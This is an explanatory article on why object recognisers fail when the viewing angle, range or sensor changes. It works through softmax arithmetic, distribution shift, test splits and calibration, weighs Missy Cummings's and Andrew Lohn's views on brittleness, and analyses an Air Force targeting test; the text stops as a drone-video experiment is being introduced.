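# Brittle recognition models: why they fail when viewing angle, range or sensor changes

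## What a recogniser learns, and what changes when the view changes

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an Air Force test of a target-recognition program trained on oblique images. On near-vertical images from a different sensor, the program was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

A recogniser is a trained model that assigns a label to an object, a person or an action in sensor data. Researchers have built recognisers that find tumours in tissue slides, name the animals in photographs from cameras left in the wild, and pick out pedestrians for cars. Each one learns from examples recorded by particular sensors, at certain angles and distances, in certain scenes, which together make up its training conditions. Accuracy often falls outside these conditions, sometimes steeply, and engineers then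 call the recogniser brittle. This happens, and the usual tests don't reveal it in advance, mostly because of the way training works.

### From pixels to a label

Training starts with a collection of images that people have labelled. A computer stores each image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (or three in a colour image). The recogniser uses this list to compute features, which are numbers that summarise something about the image, such as an edge in a certain place or a patch of rough texture. In the simplest recognisers the features are just the pixel values. A deep neural network computes its final features from the pixels through many layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts every layer. The labels don't specify that wheels or tail fins matter, so the network can learn to use any feature that helps to predict the labels in the training images, including a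 feature of the background.

Each possible label, or class, then gets a score. The recogniser multiplies every feature by a weight belonging to that class, adds up the products and adds a constant. A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, works through an example with three classes (cat, chicken and dog) whose scores for one image come out at 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Scores can be negative or larger than one, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax formula converts them. For K classes with scores s₁ to sₖ, the probability of class j is

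pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)]

In the example, the three exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the recogniser's answer is "chicken".

The formula makes the probabilities add up to one over the listed classes, whatever the image, and it doesn't measure how familiar the image is. A photograph of a tractor would also get probabilities for cat, chicken and dog, possibly with one much higher than the others. Only the differences between scores count, so anything that stretches those differences raises the top probability. Suppose the features are the raw pixels, the added constants are zero, and a new camera records every pixel at twice the old value. The scores for the same bird double to 2.0, 4.4 and 0.6, and the probability of "chicken" rises from 0.69 to 0.90.

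The weights start at roughly random values, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the recogniser gives the true label a low probability. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37; if it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). For a true chicken, the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. A small step against the slope raises the chicken score and lowers the other two in proportion to the probability each wrongly received. The computer repeats this over the whole training set many times, until the average loss has nearly stopped falling.

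Even after the model labels an image correctly, raising the probability of that label from 0.69 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.01. Once the model classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all the weights and constants that produce the final scores by the same number above one lowers the loss further without changing any answer. Training therefore steadily pushes the model towards high probabilities, based only on the training images.

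### Distribution shift

Write x for an image and y for its label, and let P be the probability distribution from which the training pairs (x, y) come. P fixes how often each combination of object, angle, range, sensor and background turns up. Let f be the recogniser and ℓ the loss on one image. What training lowers directly is the average over the n training images,

[ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

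and this average stands in for the expected error under P,

R(f, P) = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) when (x, y) comes from P.

In use, the images come from a distribution Q that differs from P. This difference is called distribution shift, and it means the user cares about R(f, Q).

A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) describes how often each image occurs and P(y | x) describes which label goes with it. When P(x) changes and P(y | x) doesn't, statisticians call this covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes it as perhaps the most widely studied kind of distribution shift. It is the natural way to think about a change of view, because a lorry photographed from above is still a lorry, even though the images are different.

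The effect on the image depends on whether the angle, range or sensor changed. A new angle reveals some surfaces and hides others. From the side, a lorry shows wheels, doors and a windscreen. From directly overhead (a depression angle of 90°, measured down from the horizontal), it is a rectangle with a shadow, and no cropping or rotating of the side view will produce the roof. At longer range, the object covers fewer pixels, so small parts blur into their neighbours and then vanish. Shorter range can also cause failures. Dive into Deep Learning describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because its training set had none. A new sensor can change the pixel values without changing the geometry, either because its resolution, noise and colour response differ or because it records a different quantity. Brightness depends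 on emitted heat in a thermal image and on echo strength in a radar image.

Low error under P does not guarantee low error under Q. Suppose P contains no overhead images, and let g be a recogniser that agrees with another recogniser, f, on every oblique image but mislabels every overhead one. Overhead images have probability zero under P, so they contribute nothing to the expected error, and R(g, P) = R(f, P). The two recognisers also have the same training loss and the same score on any test images from P, so an engineer cannot distinguish them by any measurement on data from P. Yet if Q consists of overhead images, g is always wrong, while f might always be right.

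The standard correction for covariate shift fails when the training data contain no images from a view that occurs in use. It estimates R(f, Q) from training data by weighting each image by Q(x)/P(x), so that images common in use but rare in training count for more. If 1% of the training images are overhead views and all the images in use are, each overhead training image counts a hundred times (assuming the overhead views are otherwise alike). If none are, P(x) is zero for overhead views and the weight is undefined. Even in the 1% case, average accuracy under P is a poor measure of performance on overhead views, since getting every one wrong would lower it by only one percentage point.

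The example of g is contrived. Real training doesn't deliberately put errors in unseen regions, and a network that handles oblique views well will usually keep some of that ability at steeper ones. The argument shows only that P doesn't determine how much carries over, but there is evidence that real training doesn't determine it either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting values. The fifty copies performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A larger model with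 much more pretraining held up better, falling from 86.2% to 55.5%, but its standard deviation still grew from 0.1 to 0.8 points. Within each group of copies, accuracy on the ordinary test was at best a weak guide to accuracy on the pixelated one. These networks date from 2020, and later ones may well lose less accuracy, but the ordinary test still can't show how much a newer network will lose.

Some of the drop between P and Q may be unrelated to training conditions. At long range, an image may hold too little information for any recogniser, even one trained only on such images. Keeping the test images fixed and varying the training set separates the two causes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, reports this comparison for a model that finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The model reached 49.6%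 accuracy when trained without images from the test countries, and 63.3% when some were included in the training set. The shift therefore accounts for about 14 points. The remaining gap to a perfect score has other causes, such as densely packed wheat, which is hard to separate in any country.

### Why a random test split misleads

Because a network can memorise its training images, engineers normally shuffle the collection, set part of it aside, train on the rest and report accuracy on the part set aside. This gives a fair estimate of R(f, P) if the images are independent of one another, but it gives no estimate of R(f, Q). If one aircraft took all the pictures with one camera, on one slanting pass over one airfield, the training and test images share the same angle, range, sensor and scene. A shortcut (a cue that predicts the label in this collection but isn't part of the object) then works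 as well on the test images as on the training images, so a network that uses it gets a higher score.

Holding out whole cameras for testing shows how large a loss a random split of photographs can hide. One of the datasets that Koh and colleagues assembled has photographs of 182 animal species from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. A standard network scored 47.0 on new photographs from the cameras in the training set and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. The scores are macro F1, a measure out of 100 that gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Cameras were assigned to the sets at random, so the new ones were probably no harder in themselves. They differed in angle, lighting, vegetation and the mix of animals passing by, all of which a random split of photographs would have spread evenly over both sets. However, Koh and colleagues chose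 their datasets because the drops were large, and they also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location for object recognition in driving. The use of a random split is therefore not proof that a model has a hidden loss.

Random splits can also inflate the estimate even of R(f, P). Images often come in bursts, such as successive video frames or several photographs of one leaf, and shuffling puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) tested a classifier that received no images, only readings from environmental sensors taken along with the photographs. Its macro F1 (here on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.885 under a random split, but 0.653 when each series of photographs had to fall entirely in one set. Much of the apparent skill lay in recognising the series.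 Even the lower score may be too high, because other series from the same day usually remained in the training set.

Random splits sometimes inflate scores only slightly. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compared random splits with splits that hold out whole scenes, over 30 runs on the same 2,048 satellite image patches. The mean AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.913 with random splits and 0.903 with whole scenes held out. This difference was smaller than the run-to-run variation. The amount of inflation presumably depends on how much the images within a scene resemble one another.

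Keeping groups together stops near-copies from leaking between the training and test sets, but the held-out groups may still share the training set's angle and sensor. Testing for a change of view requires splitting the data by view. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a paper on predicting traffic movements, describes a general method, which is to describe every example by some characteristic, reserve a range of that characteristic for testing, and train on the rest. For a recogniser, the characteristic could be depression angle, with everything above 60° held back. This needs no new data if the collection already covers a range of angles, but it cannot be done if every example was taken at 30°.

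### Confidence and calibration

A loss of accuracy would matter less if the recogniser's output revealed it. One possible warning signal in the output is the largest softmax probability, which engineers call the confidence. In the chicken example, it was 0.69. Confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration as perfect when, among all predictions made with confidence p, the fraction that are correct is p. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

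Suppose a recogniser labels 100 images, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.6. At the familiar angle it gets 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right, so its accuracy is 75% and it is perfectly calibrated on these images. At a new angle it produces the same confidences but gets only 25 and 15 right, so its accuracy falls to 40%. The average confidence is 75% in both cases, so an operator who watched only the confidences would not notice the drop. Engineers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged with weights for group size. This error is zero at the familiar angle. At the new angle the gaps are 0.4 and 0.3, so the error is 0.35.

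Recognisers can be overconfident even without a shift. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer network, modern at the time, was well above its accuracy on ordinary test images, while a much older 5-layer design was close to calibrated. They attribute this partly to the effect described above, in which training keeps raising probabilities after the labels are right. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a single number, chosen on held-out images, before applying softmax. A number above one flattens the probabilities without changing any answers. This often works very well, but Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and later test images come from the same distribution as the training set, so the resulting calibration, like accuracy, is a property of the recogniser under P.

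D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting values in the last stage of training, and the training photographs came from four types of camera. The researchers plotted accuracy against confidence for two of the copies on each type of camera. The two curves nearly coincided on each of the four types used in training. They diverged on a fifth type, absent from training, where the same level of confidence corresponded to different accuracies in the two copies. A clinic that had tested both copies only on the four familiar types would have had no reason to prefer either one.

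## Missy Cummings's 2020 account of brittle AI

When Defense One called the Air Force's program brittle, it took the definition from Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who then ran a Duke University laboratory on how people work with autonomous machines. In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*, a short 2020 report for the organisation Women Corporate Directors, Cummings wrote that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her longer article in *AI Magazine* in spring 2021 repeats the definition and contains most of her theory of why brittleness occurs.

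The definition covers any algorithm, and her first example involves language rather than images. In it, a program understands a New Yorker but not the same sentence from someone in Appalachia or someone with a foreign accent. The definition doesn't specify how far conditions must move or how much accuracy must fall. A little later in the report, she describes brittleness more narrowly, as when a vision algorithm can no longer recognise an object because of "some small perturbation". A recogniser that fails only after a large change fits the definition but not this description. The Air Force's program failed when both the sensor and the viewing angle changed, and the new view was much steeper, so its failure doesn't show that a small change would have made it fail.

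Cummings briefly explains in the report that a model needs tens of thousands of similar images to learn what a stop sign looks like. It extracts recurring patterns from them and learns to associate a set of mathematical relationships with a label. If something disturbs the pattern, the model no longer assigns that label. Her examples are snow that partly covers lane markings, a branch in front of a traffic sign, four stickers that made a vision algorithm read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and an experiment in which changing one pixel changed the label. None of these examples involves a new viewing angle, range or sensor.

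*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) comes closer to addressing changes in viewing angle, range and sensor. It opens with objects in unusual poses, such as a motorcycle lying on the road after a crash, and later discusses what happens when engineers fit a new sensor. It mentions distance and angle only once, where Cummings writes that learned patterns should ideally scale so that a model can detect an object from different distances and angles, but she cites no case in which this failed. A December 2021 Defense One article contains the most direct statement about viewpoint. It paraphrases her as saying that brittleness results when the training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from other vantage points, distances or conditions. The wording is the reporter's, and neither of her two texts makes the claim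 in this form.

### Bottom-up and top-down reasoning

The article's main theoretical claim is that machine learning supplies only half of what perception needs. Cognitive scientists distinguish bottom-up reasoning, which builds a model of the world from sensory information, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to drive perception and fill gaps. A driver on a snowy road sees parts of a lane marking (bottom-up) and infers where the rest runs (top-down). Cummings argues that people do this almost instantly, with little or no experience of the particular case, whereas a learned model can only reason bottom-up.

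Cummings illustrates the difference with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three V shapes and three discs, each disc with a wedge missing. Most people see two overlapping triangles, one of which has no outline. She says a vision algorithm would learn the Vs and the cut discs. A programmer could label thousands of such drawings "triangle", but she doubts that this would teach the algorithm the idea, and cites work from 2018 in which learning algorithms failed to recognise or create visual illusions.

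Cummings uses a scale of four kinds of behaviour (skills, rules, knowledge and expertise) to show when the lack of top-down reasoning matters. She had extended the scale from a scheme that the engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Uncertainty grows with each level, and so does the need for top-down reasoning.

| Level | What it involves | Cummings's driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Highly automatic control, learned by practice | Keeping the car between clear lane lines |
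| Rule | Choosing and following a stored procedure | Seeing a stop sign, slowing down and stopping |
| Knowledge | Using a mental model to interpret an unclear situation | Working out that a sign half-hidden by leaves is a stop sign |
| Expertise | Judgement where no clear rule applies | Deciding what to do when several signs conflict |

Cummings thinks learned models can do well at the skill level if their sensors are reliable, which is how she explains the impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars on sunny, well-marked roads. The same cars run into trouble in situations above the skill level. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, and the lorry driver expected the shuttle to reverse out of the way, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the two collided.

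The shuttle's problem, as Cummings describes it, was understanding another driver's intention, so the example concerns planning more than recognition. But the scale also applies to a change of view. Cummings says that uncertainty can come from the sensors as well as the scene, and a vehicle that is easy to identify from the side may take some reasoning to identify from directly above. A task that engineers had placed at the skill level would then become a knowledge-level one, even though the object hadn't changed. The scale provides no way to measure uncertainty beforehand. It doesn't specify, for example, whether a view ten degrees steeper moves a recogniser up a level. If engineers learn this only from the failure, they can use the scale to describe the failure but not to predict it.

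### More data, new sensors and readiness

Engineers usually respond to this kind of failure by collecting more examples of it. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" in both texts and asks how much of it is practical, or even possible. Filling each gap in the data takes a lot of labour, and the next gap may be one that nobody has looked for.

Cummings applies this argument to sensors. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and manufacturers were still bringing out new types in 2021. Cummings writes that whenever engineers put a new sensor into a car, they must recalibrate and retrain all the algorithms that combine the sensors' data. The car's software therefore can't be stable while its hardware is still changing, and she expected radars and cameras to change too. She doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost with a new lidar, but other researchers have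 since measured this.

She then asks how anyone could tell that such a system was ready for use, and borrows NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). Level 6 requires a prototype that works in a relevant environment. Level 7, according to the US Government Accountability Office, requires the technology to work in its final form in a realistic environment. Cummings places self-driving cars at level 6, because companies had shown them working in places like Arizona and California but not reliably in rain, snow or low sun, or on roads with faded lines. For a recogniser, the difference between levels 6 and 7 is much like the difference between testing on a random split of the data and testing with the angles, ranges and sensors of actual use.

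Her financial argument for taking the distinction seriously contains a slip. She cites a GAO finding that, for military technologies that managers had assumed were at level 7 but were really at level 6, sixty percent of the programmes' cost growth came after the move into production. She then asks whether the driverless-car industry could withstand cost growth of sixty percent or more. The finding shows when costs grew, but not by how much. Her point about premature deployment still holds, but the figure can't be used to forecast how much the industry's costs would grow.

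### Which parts are observation and which are theory

Cummings took the observations in both texts from news reports, accident investigations and other people's papers, and ran no experiments for either. The observations show that recognisers had failed in the ways she lists, but not how often. The stickers and the single pixel are also a different sort of evidence from the snow and the branch, because researchers searched for the changes that would do the most harm. Snow isn't chosen that way, so a model may be easy to trick deliberately and still cope with most weather.

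Her account of edges is the weakest part of the theory. She writes that vision algorithms typically break an image into transitions between dark and light, so a deep learning algorithm detects clusters of lines where a person sees a tiger. Edges matter to these networks, but a deep network has no fixed edge-finding step, and the features it learns can include colour and texture. A 2020 experiment, described below, found that five networks were still far more accurate than chance after heavy blurring, which removes fine edges. This result isn't decisive, since broad outlines survive a blur, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that depends on sharp lines alone.

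Jalopnik's *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* describes a study in which researchers at MIT and the company Motional attached a second network to a self-driving car's software to translate its decisions into concepts. When the car stopped near a traffic cone, the human driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the second network's translation was "approaching stopped vehicle". The researchers had trained this second network on scenes already labelled with such concepts. The result suggests that information about vehicles can be read out of the driving network, but it does not show that the network reasons with the concept of a vehicle, so it is weaker evidence against Cummings than it may seem.

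The claim about top-down reasoning is harder to test, partly because Cummings has made some versions of it much stronger than others. The strongest is in an October 2021 podcast interview for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute. She said that all neural networks learn a set of weights to represent the world, and that if a network doesn't see something that matches those weights, it "will never be able to recognize that". She added that networks cannot see close approximations. If "matches" means "resembles the training images", this is false. D'Amour and colleagues tested networks of two designs on heavily pixelated photographs, which the networks had not trained on, and the better design still labelled more than half of them correctly. The statement is true if "matches" only means "produces the right answer", but it is then true of any recogniser and doesn't explain why neural networks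 fail.

A more moderate version does predict that accuracy under unfamiliar conditions will stay poor until someone invents a different kind of reasoning, however much data and computing go into training. Some evidence already counts against this. In the pixelation test, the design with more pretraining lost far less accuracy than the smaller one, and both were ordinary networks. In the wheat-head test by Koh and colleagues, training images from the test countries raised accuracy. But even the better design in the pixelation test lost a lot of accuracy, and the wheat images helped only because the researchers knew which countries to collect them from. Cummings's practical objection, that nobody can list every condition in advance, doesn't depend on her theory of reasoning.

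She also argues that combining neural networks with symbolic AI (programs built from explicit facts and rules) will not cure brittleness. On her scale, networks approximate the bottom-up part and symbolic programs the rules, so neither covers knowledge or expertise. Her argument rests on where she places each method on the scale, and she cites no experiment that tested such a hybrid under unfamiliar conditions. She thinks AI needs an approach based on context and causes. Without one, she would allow AI in safety-critical systems only with significant human oversight. In the interview, she nevertheless accepted using image recognition to attack buildings, if the buildings don't move and the training data contain plenty of pictures of them, because she expected it to make fewer mistakes than a pilot under fire.

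### What Cummings has said since

Her later statements about recognition are milder than the interview. In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (January 2023), she wrote that networks can struggle with "even slightly different presentations" of data unlike those they trained on. Experiments could support or refute that claim in particular cases. She also wrote that engineers should find out where a system is brittle while they are still writing its requirements, since a person may have to take over at exactly those points and will need the time and information to do it.

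In July 2023, after a period as senior safety adviser at the US highway safety agency, Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that networks struggle with even basic operations when the world doesn't match their training data. She cited a self-driving car from the company Cruise that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, the software had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed it correctly. Cummings uses the crash to argue that companies must keep updating their models as they meet new kinds of vehicle. But the crash fits poorly with her earlier theory, because the software overrode correct sensor data with an expectation, which looks more like bad top-down reasoning than a lack of it.

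Since then she has written more about generative AI, which produces text or images. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for a ban until researchers can model and predict such systems' false outputs. In a September 2026 interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she says that neural networks are nondeterministic by design, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. This is a fair description of chatbots, which normally pick their words partly at random. An ordinary recogniser, however, gives the same image the same label every time, and it may be consistently wrong when the viewing angle is new.

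In the same interview, Cummings says her group drove cars in automated mode towards an inflatable dummy on a test track at 40 mph a couple of hundred times. They found that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

Tests by other organisations also support her observation that these systems fail where people would not expect it. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) describes night-time trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which cars approached a dummy at 25 mph under three levels of street lighting. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy every time it wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, which are meant to make people easier to see. A recogniser that had learned what pedestrians usually look like from its training images could fail in this way,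 but the trials measured whole braking systems, so the fault may lie in the sensor or in the rule for when to brake.

Failures like these can also become less common. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four saloon cars after dark at 25 mph, and Streetsblog USA's *AAA* (2019) reported that they struck a pedestrian dummy without slowing down. When AAA tested newer cars at about the same speed in 2025, the systems missed an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time, according to Streetsblog USA's *'Embarrassment': Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*. The cars were different, so this isn't a clean measure of progress, but it suggests that manufacturers reduced the failure over six years without eliminating it.

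### Andrew Lohn's reply

Andrew Lohn, then at Georgetown University, made an early challenge to the word "brittle" in September 2020, before the *AI Magazine* article appeared. His paper, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), cites Cummings's report among several works that call AI brittle. He took the word to imply that a system works well within certain bounds and breaks easily outside them. He doubted both parts of this description because, by the standards of safety engineering, image recognisers didn't work well even within their bounds, and outside them their accuracy mostly declined gradually.

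To test the second half, he took a thousand random photographs from ImageNet and degraded them in ten ways, each at ten levels of severity. The ten ways were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, covering part of the photograph with one large patch, and covering about the same area with many small patches. At the highest severity, the large patch measured 150 pixels on a side. He then ran five standard networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) on the degraded photographs without retraining the networks.

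Accuracy usually fell gradually. Under the most common type of blur, it dropped in a roughly straight line and then levelled off far above chance. The two VGG models were comparatively robust to changes in brightness, while Inception and Xception were more robust to noise. All five networks lost more accuracy to many small patches than to one large patch covering the same area. Lohn likens the small patches to snow, so this result partly supports one of Cummings's examples, although patches pasted on a photograph differ from snow on a lane marking.

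Lohn acknowledges that some of the declines were sudden. He also set a lower maximum for two of the three kinds of noise because they confused the networks more than they confuse people. This makes those curves look gentler than they would over a range that people find equally hard. He suggests that the networks' decline is not starkly different from people's, but he did not test people, and he cites earlier work in which people did better than networks on most such manipulations.

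Cummings used published results to compare a speech recognition system, Deep Speech 2, directly with people. The figures are the percentage of words each got wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud (1992 test set) | 3.10 | 5.03 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94 | 4.85 |
| British and other Commonwealth accents | 14.85 | 8.15 |
| Indian accents | 22.89 | 22.15 |
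| Real background noise | 21.59 | 11.84 |

This is relevant to Cummings's example of the program that can't follow an accent. The system did much worse on most accents, and its performance dropped more than people's did, but it never failed completely, and human listeners did nearly as badly on Indian accents. Lohn warns that the training data may have included similar accents and noise. If so, the figures are weak evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar conditions.

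Another reason his curves are inconclusive is that they show accuracy averaged over a thousand photographs, and an average can fall smoothly even when recognition of each photograph fails abruptly. If ten photographs each become unrecognisable at a different level of blur, each goes from right to wrong in one step, yet accuracy over the ten falls by an even ten points per level. Cummings's "small perturbation" is about a recogniser losing one object, so a smooth average offers little reassurance to someone watching one object.

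None of the ten manipulations changes the viewpoint or the sensor, and this limitation matters most for the failures described here. Blur imitates some effects of distance, and noise or altered brightness imitates some effects of a different camera, but none of the manipulations brings new surfaces into view, as a steeper angle does. Lohn's results therefore don't show whether accuracy falls gradually or sharply as the angle changes. Even a gradual decline could leave accuracy very low if the change were large enough.

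The other half of Lohn's argument is that AI has a reliability problem before it has a testing problem, even if conditions do not shift. Engineers who certify aircraft, cars and industrial equipment use safety integrity levels, which correspond roughly to tolerable rates of failure. Aviation's levels range from one failure in a thousand hours, for functions that matter little, to one in a billion hours. The best ImageNet classifiers in 2020 put the right label first for somewhat under 90% of photographs. A model that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so to fail only once in a thousand hours it could get only one image in 36 million wrong, an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The least strict level for cars is a thousand times more demanding.

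The calculation treats every wrong label as a failure of the whole system, which Lohn recognises is too severe. Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts by duplicating them, letting a person intervene, or restricting where the system operates. But duplication works only if the parts fail independently, and a change of view may make them fail together. For example, two recognisers trained on the same oblique images may well both fail when the aircraft flies overhead.

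Lohn doubts that detecting unfamiliar inputs is enough when a system cannot stop safely, so he proposes that certifiers directly measure how well the system performs on those inputs. They would grade the conditions a system might meet, from in-distribution to very far out of distribution, estimate how often each grade will occur, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. For a recogniser on an aircraft, the grades could be bands of depression angle, each with its own accuracy figure.

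## From an oblique to an overhead view: an Air Force test and a drone-video experiment

Lohn proposed grading a recogniser by bands of depression angle, which requires test images from every band. The public account of the Air Force's target-recognition test covers only two conditions, which differed in three known ways, including the angle. A 2026 experiment with drone videos comes much closer to varying only the angle.

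### What the Air Force tested

The account comes from Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. According to Defense One, the oblique training images came from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile, and the near-vertical test images came from one used to look for several. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its 90% confidence worried him more. He didn't blame the algorithm, because the Air Force had given it the wrong training data.

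Simpson's explanation is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and he described only two of the eight possible combinations. A run with the first sensor at a near-vertical angle, still looking for one missile, would have shown how much of the loss came from the angle. The fix depends on the cause. If the second sensor merely recorded brighter images, rescaling the pixel values might recover much of the accuracy, but an unfamiliar view probably calls for training images taken from above.

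The number of missiles could have lowered the score simply because of how the test was scored. Suppose the program identifies each missile correctly 70% of the time from any angle, and each test image contains four missiles. If the testers count an image as correct only when all four answers are right, and the errors are independent, the score is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Nothing indicates that the Air Force scored the test this way, but Simpson didn't say whether the 25% referred to missiles, images or alarms. He also gave no accuracy figure for the oblique images. Defense One reports only that the program performed well when conditions were perfect, so the size of the drop is unknown.

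The 90% is ambiguous too. Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He may have meant that the program's average confidence was 90%, in which case the expected calibration error was at least 0.65, nearly twice the error in the invented example of 100 images above. Or he may have meant that the program was confident about 90% of its answers, by some threshold he didn't give. Then at least 65% of all its answers were both confident and wrong, because only 25% were right.

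The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a paper on the test, and Defense One gives no sample size. If the program got 5 of 20 images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 11% to 47%. If it got 500 of 2,000 right, the interval would run from about 23% to 27%.

Defense One also called the change of conditions "a subtle tweak", which seems wrong for a new sensor at a very different angle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021), a news digest, repeated the phrase. Other retellings altered the facts. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* called the surface-to-surface missile a surface-to-air one, perhaps because Defense One mentions surface-to-air missiles elsewhere. Fudzilla wrote that Simpson called the program a good example of brittle AI, but in Defense One the reporter applies that label. A later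 Air Force Times article attributed the 25% to "real conditions", which suggests a failure in the field, but Defense One describes only a test of an experimental program. All of these accounts derive from the Defense One article, so they add no independent evidence.

Defense One explains why the Air Force couldn't just collect more images. A car company can film pedestrians from as many angles as it likes, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get. Armed forces may also have many images of one kind, such as overhead views from satellites or drones, and very few of any other kind, because nobody needed them on the battlefield. Researchers have therefore turned increasingly to synthetic training data, which they generate from real images. Simpson's example went in the less expected direction, since the program had learned from oblique views and failed on overhead ones.

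### How much of a vehicle changes with the angle

Simpson gave no figures for "oblique" and "near-vertical", but some geometry gives an idea of how much such a change could matter. Take a box-shaped vehicle of height H and width W, with its long side towards a distant camera that looks down at depression angle δ. In the image, the vehicle consists of two strips, with the side below and the roof above. The side stands upright, so it appears at its full height to a level camera and shrinks as the camera climbs. Its projected height is H cos δ. The roof lies flat, so a level camera can't see it at all, and its strip grows as W sin δ. The side's share of the projected height is therefore

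H cos δ / (H cos δ + W sin δ)

For a vehicle 2 m high and 2 m wide, the formula gives these values:

| Depression angle | Side | Roof | Side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1.88 m | 0.68 m | 73% |
| 40° | 1.53 m | 1.29 m | 54% |
| 60° | 1.00 m | 1.73 m | 37% |
| 80° | 0.35 m | 1.97 m | 15% |
| 90° | 0 m | 2.00 m | 0% |

At 80°, the wheels, doors and side windows fit into a strip less than a fifth as high as at 20°. The roof, a thin, foreshortened band at 20°, now takes up most of the vehicle's image. The vehicle's length runs across the image and doesn't change, so part of the outline remains even from straight above. A recogniser trained on overhead views could use the vehicle's full plan, including the proportions of cab and load, so these views aren't necessarily less informative.

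The range usually changes with the angle. For an aircraft at altitude h, the distance to the vehicle is h / sin δ, so flying from the 20° position to the 80° position at constant height cuts the distance to roughly a third. Each metre of the vehicle then covers about 2.9 times as many pixels in each direction. A test that compares images from two points on the same flight measures both effects together unless the engineers resize the images, and resizing can't restore detail missing from the more distant image.

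The formula describes how much of the picture changes, which is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. The loss depends on which features a recogniser uses, so measuring it takes an experiment. One recogniser might rely on the vehicle's length, which stays visible from every angle, while another might rely on a sliver of sky that disappears when the camera tilts down.

### Drone videos sorted by angle

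In *UAV-OVO* (May 2026), Xia, Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment on models that name what a person in a drone video is doing. They used UAV-Human, an existing collection of drone videos covering 155 actions. The researchers trained the models on videos with depression angles between 0° and 30°, then tested them twice on the same 155 actions, once with other videos from that range and once with videos from above 40°. They left out the 3,275 videos between 30° and 40° so that an error of a few degrees in an estimated angle would rarely put a video in the wrong group.

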